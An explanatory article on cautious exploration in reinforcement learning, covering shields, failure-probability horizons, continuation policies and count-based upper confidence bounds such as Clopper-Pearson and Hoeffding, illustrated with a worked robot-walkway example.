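# Cautious exploration in reinforcement learning: permitting actions by an upper bound on their probability of failure

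## Learning by trial when some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. It isn't told which action would have been right, so it has to try actions, and some end badly. Cautious exploration limits which actions the agent may try. The agent counts the outcomes of each action, uses the counts to calculate the highest plausible probability that the action will lead to an unsafe state, meaning one it must not enter, and avoids the action if that probability is too high.

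Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of future states depends only on the current state, not on the states before it. This assumption simplifies the mathematics. It also makes counting outcomes useful, because every try of an action in a given state is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so tries made at different times can be counted together.

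A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. The learning agent cannot compute such a policy directly because it does not know the transition probabilities.

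It can do without them, up to a point. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a very simple procedure finds the optimal policy by experience alone. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, its current estimate of the discounted reward to be had by taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it blends the old estimate with what has just happened:

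new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the state reached, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · (1 + 4.5), or 2.35. A surprising step changes the estimate only slightly, so it takes many steps to reach the correct value.

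The proof requires bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink, though not too fast. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which is the condition that matters here. Watkins and Dayan concede that this condition may look strong, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random. An action that did poorly in ten tries may have done so by chance, and an agent that never tries it again cannot find out.

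No agent runs forever, so in practice the condition means that the agent keeps experimenting. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate exploits what it knows. To explore, it must sometimes take a different action. A common method is to pick an action at random on a small fraction of steps, say one in ten, without considering what that action might do.

Trying every action over and over is harmless for a program learning a board game, since it can start a new game after each loss. Watkins and Dayan's proof does not require the tries to form one continuous run, so a simulator can restart the agent from any state. A robot that has fallen down a stairwell cannot be restarted this way. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot each time, the probability that it does so within 100 tries is about 63 per cent. That probability approaches one as the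 number of tries goes to infinity, as the proof requires. A destroyed robot can no longer learn, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) traces the problem to the assumption of ergodicity, which most work on exploration treats as a technicality. A Markov decision process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy or, as the paper puts it informally, if any mistake can be forgiven eventually. Efficiency guarantees for exploration tend to depend on ergodicity, but most physical systems are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly itself back to the landing pad. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) accepts the assumptions of ergodicity and unlimited attempts for virtual environments where a restart is always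 possible, but rejects them for expensive autonomous platforms and for robots that work close to people.

When an accurate simulator is available, it makes sense to train the agent there until its policy is good before using the real machine. Otherwise, the agent has to learn some of what it needs on the machine itself, so how it behaves while learning matters as much as its final policy.

### Hope for reward, fear of harm

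When an agent has tried an action only a few times, its estimate of what the action does has a wide margin of error. The agent can treat that margin in two ways.

An optimistic agent acts as though the true value of each action lay at the favourable end of its plausible range. R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that Moldovan and Abbeel use as their example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any transition the agent does not yet know well, which draws the agent towards what it has not tried. A milder version ranks actions by their estimated value plus a margin such as c · √(ln t / N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, t is the number of steps so far and c sets the size of the margin. An action with few tries has a large margin, which leads the agent to try it. If the results are poor, the estimate drops and the margin narrows, so the agent corrects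 its mistaken optimism and moves on to other actions.

A pessimistic agent acts as though the worst plausible estimate were true. Unlike mistaken optimism, mistaken pessimism doesn't get corrected, because the agent collects no data on actions it avoids. An agent that was pessimistic about everything would stay with whatever it tried first. Optimism is therefore better for reward. Pessimism is better for avoiding ruin, because an optimistic agent would discover its mistake only by having the accident.

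An agent can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about failure at the same time because these are separate quantities. It estimates each with a margin of error and uses the upper end of the range, which is the best case the data allow for reward and the worst case for failure. The agent first rules out actions whose worst-case chance of failure is too high, then chooses the remaining action with the highest best-case reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the two are treated differently because poor performance is tolerable during learning, but safety must hold in every episode.

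SOOPER plans in a learned model of the environment, where it can seek reward or information without failures doing any harm. On the real machine, it adds the harm incurred so far to a pessimistic forecast of future harm, and switches to a conservative policy supplied beforehand when the sum reaches a fixed budget. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) instead applies pessimism about safety and optimism about reward in separate phases. The agent first only enlarges the set of states it can certify as safe under pessimistic assumptions, then stays inside that set and uses an upper confidence bound on reward to guide its actions. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also combines pessimism about safety with optimism about reward, for control systems whose dynamics are unknown.

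*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that risk-averse agents explore too little and settle for poor policies. Its exploration policy therefore combines an upper bound on reward with a *lower* bound on cost, rather than a cautious upper bound. This treats little-known actions as both more rewarding and less costly than estimated, which is reasonable where a violation means a fine or a worn part, but wrong where a single violation ends the run.

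A pessimistic agent also needs some initial knowledge. Without any, it must assume that every action is certain to fail, so it cannot act. SOOPER's guarantee assumes a policy that is already safe given what is known at the outset. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make the general point that an agent can avoid undesirable states altogether only if it is given outside knowledge. Methods differ considerably in how much outside knowledge they require.

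### Early work on safe exploration

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) argued against the simplest approach to unsafe states, which is to attach a large negative reward to them and use ordinary learning. Their example, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (first published in 2005), is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The reward measures the plant's yield, and it seems improper to express an explosion in units of yield, especially if lives are at stake. A practical objection is that, however large the penalty, the operator still doesn't know how probable an explosion is.

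They instead defined the risk of a policy π from a starting state x as the probability that an agent following π from x ever enters an "error state", their term for an unsafe state. The user sets a threshold ω, and the agent looks for the highest-value policy whose risk is at most ω. If the agent receives a signal of 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise, and each run ends there, the expected total of that signal equals the probability of failure, so the methods that estimate reward can also estimate risk.

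Their algorithm starts with the policy of least risk and gives reward increasing weight until some state's risk exceeds the threshold, ω. They tested it on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two sides, where moves went in an unintended direction 21 per cent of the time, and set ω at 0.13. The policy that ignored risk had a mean value of 0.46, but two squares exceeded the threshold. The policy of least risk kept all squares outside the error states below the threshold, with a mean value of 0.442. Reducing risk lowered the mean value only slightly here, but a small grid is weak evidence of how much value would be lost in other problems.

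This work constrains the final policy. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) objects that the agent must visit error states repeatedly to learn the risk of a state, so it must have the car collisions and helicopter crashes it is learning to avoid.

Moldovan and Abbeel applied the constraint during learning and defined safety differently. They call an exploration policy safe at level δ if an agent called back at a random moment can return to its starting point with probability at least δ, averaged over its beliefs about the environment. Determining whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large instance. They therefore used a stricter condition that is quick to check and implies the original one.

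They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars, with real terrain data, for 15,000 steps. They measured what the rover learned by the fall in entropy, or uncertainty, about the heights of the ground. With no safety constraint the fall was only 3,214, because the rover drove into a crater and stayed there. It was 7,680 with a strict constraint (δ = 0.98) and 35,975 with a looser one (δ = 0.70). The constraint helped the rover learn more because the terrain had traps for it to avoid.

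Another comparison is directly relevant to methods that rely on counts. It used the same 0.98 constraint but computed it from the average transition probabilities, with no allowance for error in them. The rover did as badly as with no constraint at all.

Safe exploration requires avoiding dangerous ground as well as being able to return. A later rover study, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), compared agents that respected only one of these requirements and concluded that neither is enough alone. The agent that avoided danger but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path onward.

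Alshiekh and colleagues took a third approach, from the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. They put a separate component called a shield between the agent and the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards, and it is meant to interfere as little as possible. Engineers compute it before learning starts, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of how the environment behaves. The calculation accounts for what could happen later, so if a car is heading for a cliff, the shield must make it brake while braking can still help.

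*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) surveys later shields, which no longer rely on certainties. They compute the probability that an action leads to a violation and allow the action if that probability is below a threshold. The survey also shows that learning can still converge under a shield. As long as the shield's restrictions stay fixed, the agent is in effect learning in another MDP with fewer actions, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs converges on that one. But the safety guarantee depends on the model, because the shield will not prevent an accident caused by something the model leaves out.

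An agent in an unfamiliar environment starts without a model of its dynamics, but it can estimate one by counting the outcomes of its actions. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) introduces Cautious RL, an algorithm that permits a wider range of actions as the agent learns more about the dynamics.

### The walkway

The calculations below use a small invented example. A robot is learning to cross a walkway that is open on one side. It stands in the middle in state M and at the edge in state E. A fall is the unsafe state. From M the robot can take an "outer step" towards the open side. At E it can "retreat" or "advance". So far it has tried each of these three actions 20 times.

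| State | Action | What followed in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| M (middle) | outer step | reached E 18 times, stayed in M 2 times |
| E (edge) | retreat | fell once, did not fall 19 times |
| E (edge) | advance | fell 4 times, did not fall 16 times |

The example takes the five falls as given. The bound on an action's failure probability must be below a preset limit, called the critical probability, which is 0.10 here.

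No outer step has itself ended in a fall. The robot risks falling one step later, at the edge, and the probability depends on what it does there.

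## The probability of failure within a fixed number of steps

To measure the risk of the outer step, the agent must choose a horizon, H, which is the number of future steps over which it computes risk. The failure probability F_H(s, a) is the chance that the agent enters an unsafe state within H steps, the first of which is taking action a in state s. The danger of the outer step does not show at H = 1 but does at H = 2.

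The calculation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. When no steps remain, the agent either is in an unsafe state or is not:

F_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

When n steps remain, an action's failure probability is the average over the states it may lead to, weighted by the chance of reaching each one:

F_n(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F_{n−1}(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. An unsafe state has the value 1 at every stage, so a run that enters one counts as failed even if the agent could later return to a safe state. In any other state, F_n(s) equals F_n(s, a) for the action a that the agent takes there. Applying the rule H times gives F_H(s, a).

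Because of the Markov assumption, the calculation needs to store only one number per state. In a grid of 400 squares, with five actions and five possible next squares for each action, one pass over the grid takes 10,000 multiplications. Following every path separately would create 25 branches per step, or almost 10 million paths after five steps. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method for Atari games that can only query a simulator and in the worst case has to try every path. It already requires substantial computation at a horizon of five steps.

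The step count differs slightly between papers. Mitta and colleagues count the assessed action as the first of the H steps, as we do here. The formulas of Hasanbeig and colleagues, as printed, apply H updates and then add the assessed action, so they cover H + 1 steps.

### What the agent does after the action

The phrase "whichever action the agent takes there" does not specify the action, so F_H has no value until a rule for choosing it is given. The agent cannot use its own future behaviour as that rule, because its behaviour will depend on the risk estimates the agent is trying to compute. Fixing a continuation policy, a rule that the agent is assumed to follow after the action under assessment, avoids this circularity.

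The choice can decide whether the agent may act at all. On the walkway, the observed frequency of a fall was 0.05 for retreating from the edge and 0.20 for advancing, and the outer step reached the edge with a frequency of 0.9. Otherwise the robot stayed in the middle, where one more outer step cannot cause a fall. Over two steps, the failure probability of the outer step is therefore:

- 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 if the robot then does the safest thing
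- 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 if it then does the worst thing

A limit of 0.10 permits the outer step in the first case and blocks it in the second, on exactly the same data. A robot that tossed a coin at the edge would have a risk of 0.9 × 0.125, or about 0.11, and the limit would block that too. (All these figures take the observed frequencies at face value, with no allowance for sampling error.)

Mitta and colleagues assume the safest continuation, in which the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk in every later state. They defend this with the example of someone learning to fly a remote-control helicopter, who lifts off a little, lands at once, and repeats this until comfortable, then tries something slightly bolder and lands again. Because the learner returns to safety after each small risk, it makes sense to include that return when estimating the risk.

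"Safest" here means safest according to the agent's current estimates. If a few lucky tries made advancing look safer than retreating, the calculation would use advancing as the robot's action, and so would estimate the true risk of advancing.

This choice can understate the risk, because the agent need not retreat. In the algorithm of Mitta and colleagues, the agent must take the lowest-risk action only when no action passes the limit. Otherwise it can take any permitted action, and it will tend to pick one with a high reward. On the walkway, the limit happens to prevent this error, because advancing has a risk of 0.20 and is forbidden. If advancing had a risk of 0.09, the limit would permit it, and the two-step risk of the outer step could be as high as 0.081 instead of 0.045.

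Hasanbeig and colleagues assume the worst continuation by taking the minimum, over all actions, of the probability of staying safe at each step of their recursion. The resulting bound holds whatever the agent does within the horizon, provided the transition probabilities are right. But the method can forbid a harmless action because a reckless one is available soon afterward. For example, a car on an ordinary road could always swerve into a wall, and they calculate the risk as if it will. They also motivate their method with a trainee helicopter pilot who always makes sure that a safe landing is possible. That example fits the safest continuation better than their own formula, in which the possibility of a safe landing makes no difference.

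The gap between the two assumptions can be wide even in a tiny problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three hazards in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third, so its failure probability from the start is 0.1 if it acts as safely as possible and 0.271 if it acts as dangerously as possible. In the paper's experiments, a shield built on the pessimistic assumption was overly conservative, while one built on the optimistic assumption blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. These shields track risk over the whole run and have no fixed horizon, so the results are only indirect evidence about the rules discussed here.

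The third option is a fixed backup policy that the agent can switch to on demand. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) computes the risk of taking the proposed action once and then handing control to the backup policy. If that risk is too high, the backup policy takes over immediately. This answers the objection that the agent might not retreat. However, a fixed policy can't permit more actions than the safest continuation does, and a poor one will rule out actions from which a better one could have recovered. Goodall and Belardinelli train their backup policy to minimise the chance of failure, so it should approach the safest continuation as learning proceeds.

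A backup policy also helps prevent failures after the horizon. F_H does not count these, so it gives a robot about to fall off the walkway at step H the same score, zero, as one standing in the middle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires more than survival up to the last step. With a stated probability, the backup policy must be able to return the system within N steps to a region where the policy can keep it indefinitely.

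### What the agent has to see

The recursion starts from the labels of the states, which are 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest. A robot in a new building does not have a map of every stairwell, but its sensors may show it the ones nearby. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can read the label of any state it could reach within a set number of steps, called the observation radius. Distance is counted in moves, so a square on the other side of a wall may be far away. Mitta and colleagues make the same assumption, but also allow for uncertain sensor readings. If the robot is 70 per cent sure that a dark patch is a hole, the recursion can start from 0.7 there instead of 1.

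The horizon should not exceed the radius within which the agent can observe the labels of states. A calculation over H steps involves states up to H moves away, so a longer horizon requires an assumption about states whose labels the agent cannot see. The two papers make opposite assumptions. Mitta and colleagues assign a failure probability of 1 only to unsafe states the agent has observed, which means that an unobserved unsafe state is treated as safe. Hasanbeig and colleagues count everything outside the visible safe area as a failure.

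Suppose the robot in the middle of the walkway can see the edge but not the drop beyond it. With a horizon of two, the first rule gives the outer step a risk of zero, a dangerous underestimate. The second rule treats any unseen ground past the edge as if it were the drop, which is safe but would also keep the robot away from good ground. The formulas of Hasanbeig and colleagues begin with the horizon equal to the radius, and their extra step extends the calculation one move past what the agent can see, so it errs on the side of caution.

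Looking more steps ahead costs money and takes more computing time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) tested longer horizons in Pacman, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. Each extra step required new sensors to detect ghosts further away, and the computation grew exponentially with the horizon. Going from one step to two still improved both safety and reward considerably. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this growth by using one-step risk signals to learn how likely a sequence of actions is to finish safely. This gives a longer view without a complete model of the environment, but the long-range probability is a learned prediction rather than a calculation from known labels.

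### How far ahead to look

A longer horizon can never lower the failure probability under the safest or the worst continuation, since every run that fails within ten steps has also failed within twenty. If the limit stays the same, lengthening the horizon can therefore only make the rule stricter. A longer horizon can also let the agent detect a failure while it is still avoidable. With a shorter one, the agent may calculate the risk as zero until the failure is unavoidable, and lowering the limit would not help, because a calculated risk of zero is below any limit above zero.

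These effects are hard to separate experimentally. Mitta and colleagues compared horizons of two and three steps in Pacman, with one training run for each, stopping when 75 per cent of all episodes so far had been successful. The agent with the shorter horizon needed 311 episodes and failed in 77, while the agent with the longer horizon needed 275 and failed in 68. The stopping rule fixes the failure rate at about a quarter in both runs, so the only meaningful difference is the number of episodes needed. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the agent with the longer horizon moved away from danger earlier, but they concede that the longer horizon may simply have had the same effect as lowering the limit.

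Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent was given the safe states and the possible transitions in advance and learned only the transition probabilities. No observation radius limited the horizon, so they could try horizons from 6 to 200 steps. The probability of failure within the horizon was computed for the safest continuation after each action, and the shield's limit was 0.05. They trained 100 agents for each setting and computed how often the final policy would enter an unsafe state in an episode.

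Two of the five simulated worlds show a strong effect. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The pull is stronger closer to the well, later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through an exit.

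| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, the shield had no effect on the reward or the failure rate at horizons of up to 75 steps. At 100 steps it blocked the dangerous road, and longer horizons gave the same result. The shield had no intermediate effect because the agent makes only one decision, at the junction.

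Most of the danger in crossroads must come late, because a shield with a horizon of 25 did not close the road. If the risk were constant, a 40.1 per cent probability of failure over 100 steps would mean a risk of about 0.5 per cent per step. The probability of failure would then pass the 5 per cent limit after 11 steps, and the shield would have closed the road. Crossroads was built to demonstrate what can go wrong, and it does not show how often real dangers are so well hidden.

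In Gravity, longer horizons gradually reduced both failures and reward, and the reward lost per failure avoided steadily grew. Lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 50 lowered the failure rate by 34 percentage points and the reward by about 5 units. Lengthening it from 100 to 200 lowered the failure rate by 2.5 points and the reward by 7 units, leaving the agent with almost no reward. The failure rate at the shortest horizon was 47.1 per cent despite a limit of 5 per cent, because the limit applies afresh at each step and small risks add up over a run.

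The lost reward is partly due to the use of learned transition probabilities, not only to the long horizon. When Brorholt and colleagues gave the shield the true probabilities at a horizon of 100, the agent earned 19.86 with 4.5 per cent unsafe episodes. With learned probabilities, it earned 8.27 at nearly the same failure rate. The learned shield assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data, and the resulting overestimates of risk probably accumulate over a long horizon.

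In the other three worlds the horizon mattered much less. Episodes in a simulated aircraft encounter last only 20 steps, so a horizon longer than that made no difference. In a world with a stationary predator, the failure rate varied between 3.1 and 4.9 per cent without a clear trend. In a world with sinkholes, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps raised the reward from 48.50 to 57.18, while the failure rate stayed at around 3.5 per cent.

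A walking robot can also fail after a delay, for example by falling several steps after it scuffs a foot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up for the next H steps. The network learned from recorded runs, so the continuation policy was in effect however the robot had been acting in those runs. When they varied H, longer horizons were better at preventing delayed falls, but they were harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

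The right horizon depends on how many steps it takes for a mistake to lead to failure. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know this number, and if its sensors reach only two or three steps ahead, it could not use it even if it did.

### Expected cost and worst-case safety

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning instead assigns each step a cost as well as a reward, and requires the expected total cost to stay below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this approach to its mathematical form. Expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so existing theory and algorithms carry over.

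Expected cost can hide the difference between rare and frequent failures. Suppose every step in an unsafe state costs 1. One policy fails in 1 run out of 100 and then stays in the unsafe state for 50 steps. Another fails in 50 runs out of 100 but gets out after one step. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, while their failure probabilities are 0.01 and 0.50. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a cost limit, says plainly that the limit does not guarantee that each run will stay within it. (A limit on failure probability does not guarantee this for each run either, but it does limit the share of runs that fail.)

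The two quantities are equal in the set-up of Geibel and Wysotzki, where each run ends at its first failure, but discounting makes them differ. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent as much as an immediate one, so a late danger like the one in crossroads would add almost nothing to the total. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by giving every failure the same weight, regardless of when it happens.

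A strict enough cost limit can also keep the failure probability down. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the expected number of unsafe steps to stay below δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than this expected number, so it is also below δ. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that fails in one run out of 100 and then stays in unsafe states for 50 steps meets a 5 per cent limit on failure probability but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, which is above the corresponding cost limit of 0.05. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds which indicate that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

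Worst-case safety, which the original, "classical" shields enforce, is stricter than either. These shields block any action that might leave the agent unable to guarantee that it avoids an unsafe state. Worst-case safety differs from the worst continuation, which assumes bad choices but still averages over chance outcomes. On the walkway, both actions at the edge have ended in falls, so a classical shield would block the outer step, even though its risk may be only 0.045.

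A classical shield can leave an agent with very few permitted actions. Heck and colleagues tested one on a corridor of 15 cells with slippery patches and a pit. It kept the failure probability at zero but permitted only 2 per cent of the choices made by an agent trained only for reward. A shield that allowed a failure probability of up to 0.2 permitted 96.8 per cent of those choices, and the agent's failure probability was 0.125.

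## Upper bounds on failure computed from visit counts

So far the walkway calculations have treated observed frequencies as true probabilities. The robot fell once in 20 retreats from the edge, so its failure probability was estimated as 0.05. But if the true probability were 0.20, the robot would still have about a 7 per cent chance of falling no more than once in 20 tries. A cautious agent therefore needs an upper confidence bound, a value computed from the counts that exceeds the true failure probability with a stated confidence.

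### Bounds for a single action

Suppose the agent has tried an action n times and failed k times. The point estimate of the failure probability, k/n, is zero for any action that has never failed, whether the agent has tried it twice or 2,000 times. An upper bound adds a margin that shrinks as n grows, and the size of the margin depends heavily on the method.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure probability p satisfies

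p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the error rate, which is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. (Papers often print ln(2/δ) because they use a two-sided interval, which can be wrong in either direction.) Halving the margin takes four times as many tries. The inequality holds for the average of any bounded quantity and doesn't use the fact that each try either fails or does not, so the bound is loose when failures are rare.

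The Clopper-Pearson bound applies specifically to counts of this kind. It is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures in n tries is exactly δ. When there are no failures, that chance is (1 − p)^n, and solving for p gives

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

If none of n visits led to failure, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure probability is close to 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft compared methods of estimating transition probabilities in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) and found that Clopper-Pearson needs fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality for the same precision. They particularly recommend it for frequencies close to 0 or 1, and rare failures have frequencies close to 0.

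A Bayesian agent works differently. It starts from a prior, which is what it believes before any visits, and updates that belief with each outcome. Mitta and colleagues represent the belief by a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to one. For each possible next state j the agent stores a number α_j. These numbers begin as imaginary counts that express the prior, and the agent adds 1 to α_j whenever the action leads to j. If α_0 is their sum, then

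- the expected probability of j is α_j / α_0
- its variance is α_j(α_0 − α_j) / (α_0²(α_0 + 1))
- the covariance between the probabilities of j and k is −α_j α_k / (α_0²(α_0 + 1))

The covariance is negative because the probabilities of the next states must sum to one, so if one next state is more likely than the agent estimates, the others must together be less likely.

Suppose the only outcomes are a fall and no fall, and the agent starts with one imaginary count of each. This is the uniform prior, which treats every probability of a fall as equally plausible. After 100 tries without a fall, the counts are 1 and 101. The expected probability of a fall is 1/102, or 0.0098, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.0097. The agent can then set its bound at the 95 per cent quantile, the value below which 95 per cent of its belief lies. With a uniform prior, this bound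 equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a record with one more safe try.

For risk over several steps the full distribution has no simple formula, so Mitta and colleagues use only the mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality turns these into a bound that holds with probability at least C, whatever the shape of the distribution:

p ≤ mean + √(variance × C/(1 − C))

At C = 0.95 the margin is 4.36 standard deviations. For a normal distribution 1.64 would be enough, so the inequality pays for its generality with a wider margin. (How Mitta and colleagues vary C during learning comes later.)

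The table compares the four bounds at 95 per cent confidence, using the uniform prior for the Bayesian ones.

| Bound | 1 fall in 20 tries | No falls in 100 tries | Tries without a fall needed for a bound below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.324 | 0.122 | 14,979 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.216 | 0.030 | 299 |
| Exact posterior quantile | 0.207 | 0.029 | 298 |
| Cantelli | 0.352 | 0.052 | 534 |

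An agent that uses Hoeffding's inequality needs about 50 times as much accident-free experience as one that uses Clopper-Pearson before it can certify a risk below 1 per cent. Cantelli's bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's on the long accident-free record but slightly looser on the short one.

### What 95 per cent confidence means

Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper-Pearson bound are frequentist, meaning that the failure probability is a fixed number and the bound varies with the data. If many robots each tried the action 100 times and computed a 95 per cent upper bound, at least 95 per cent of the bounds would be at or above the true failure probability, whatever it is.

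For example, suppose the true probability p of a fall is 0.03. About 4.8 per cent of robots will have no falls in 100 tries and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound of just under 0.03, which is too low. The rest will have at least one fall and get a bound of 0.047 or more. If p is 0.02, every robot's bound will be above p, because the lowest bound that 100 tries can produce is just under 0.03. The method is therefore more cautious than its stated confidence level implies for many values of p.

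Meggendorfer and colleagues require this property to hold for every p. Several popular methods achieve 95 per cent only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1, so they may fall short for the values near zero that matter to a cautious agent. The Wald interval, the usual textbook formula, gives an upper bound of exactly zero for an action that has not yet failed.

In a Bayesian bound, 95 per cent is the degree of belief that this particular action's probability of failure lies below the bound, given the data and the prior. That is closer to what an agent needs when deciding whether to act, but it is only as reliable as the prior. Suppose a designer gives a robot a prior equivalent to 1,000 safe tries and one fall. The 95 per cent bound is 0.003 before the robot has tried the action. If the true probability is 0.03 and the robot falls three times in its first 100 tries, the bound rises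 only to about 0.007. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for an unknown system in general, though they accept them where a prior is known.

### Several steps: assuming the worst within intervals

To bound the risk of the outer step, the agent has to combine bounds on different actions. One way is to model the environment as an interval MDP, a Markov decision process in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) explains that an interval MDP represents the set of all ordinary MDPs whose transition probabilities fall within the intervals. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst MDP in this set.

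The calculation has the same form and starting values as the earlier recursion for F_n, with one extra maximisation:

U_n(s, a) = max Σ P′(s′) · U_{n−1}(s′)

The maximum is over all sets of probabilities P′ that lie inside the intervals for action a in state s and add up to one. If the agent continues as safely as possible, U_n(s) for a safe state s is the smallest U_n(s, a) over the available actions.

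To find the maximum, the agent gives every next state the lower end of its interval, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest states first, up to the upper end of each interval. Suppose an action causes a fall with a probability between 0 and 0.3, and the probabilities of reaching the edge and the middle are each between 0.3 and 0.6. The later risk is 0.2 from the edge and zero from the middle. The lower ends add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, 0.3 goes to the fall and 0.1 to the edge, which raises the edge's probability to 0.4. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.38. Using the upper ends for both the fall and the edge would give 0.42, but the probabilities would then add up to at least 1.2, because the middle has a probability of at least 0.3.

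If every interval contains the true probability, U_H(s, a) is at least the true chance of failure when the agent takes a and then follows the actions the recursion selected. This holds for any amount of data, though with few tries the intervals are wide and the bound is high.

On the walkway, the robot reached the edge in 18 of 20 outer steps and fell in 1 of 20 retreats. Suppose its continuation policy is to retreat. Each of these actions has only two outcomes that matter, so the robot needs one upper bound for each. At 95 per cent confidence, Clopper-Pearson gives 0.982 for reaching the edge and 0.216 for falling. Each bound is wrong with a probability of at most 5 per cent, so both are right with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The bound on the outer step is

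0.982 × 0.216 = 0.21

The critical probability is 0.10, so the robot may not take the outer step, although its point estimate is only 0.045.

Suppose the robot has ten times the data in the same proportions, with 180 arrivals at the edge in 200 outer steps and 10 falls in 200 retreats. The two bounds drop to about 0.93 and 0.083, and their product to about 0.08, so the robot may take the outer step. The point estimate is still 0.045. With Hoeffding's inequality, the product of the bounds would be 0.13, which is still too high, and the robot would need about 500 tries of each action before it could take the outer step.

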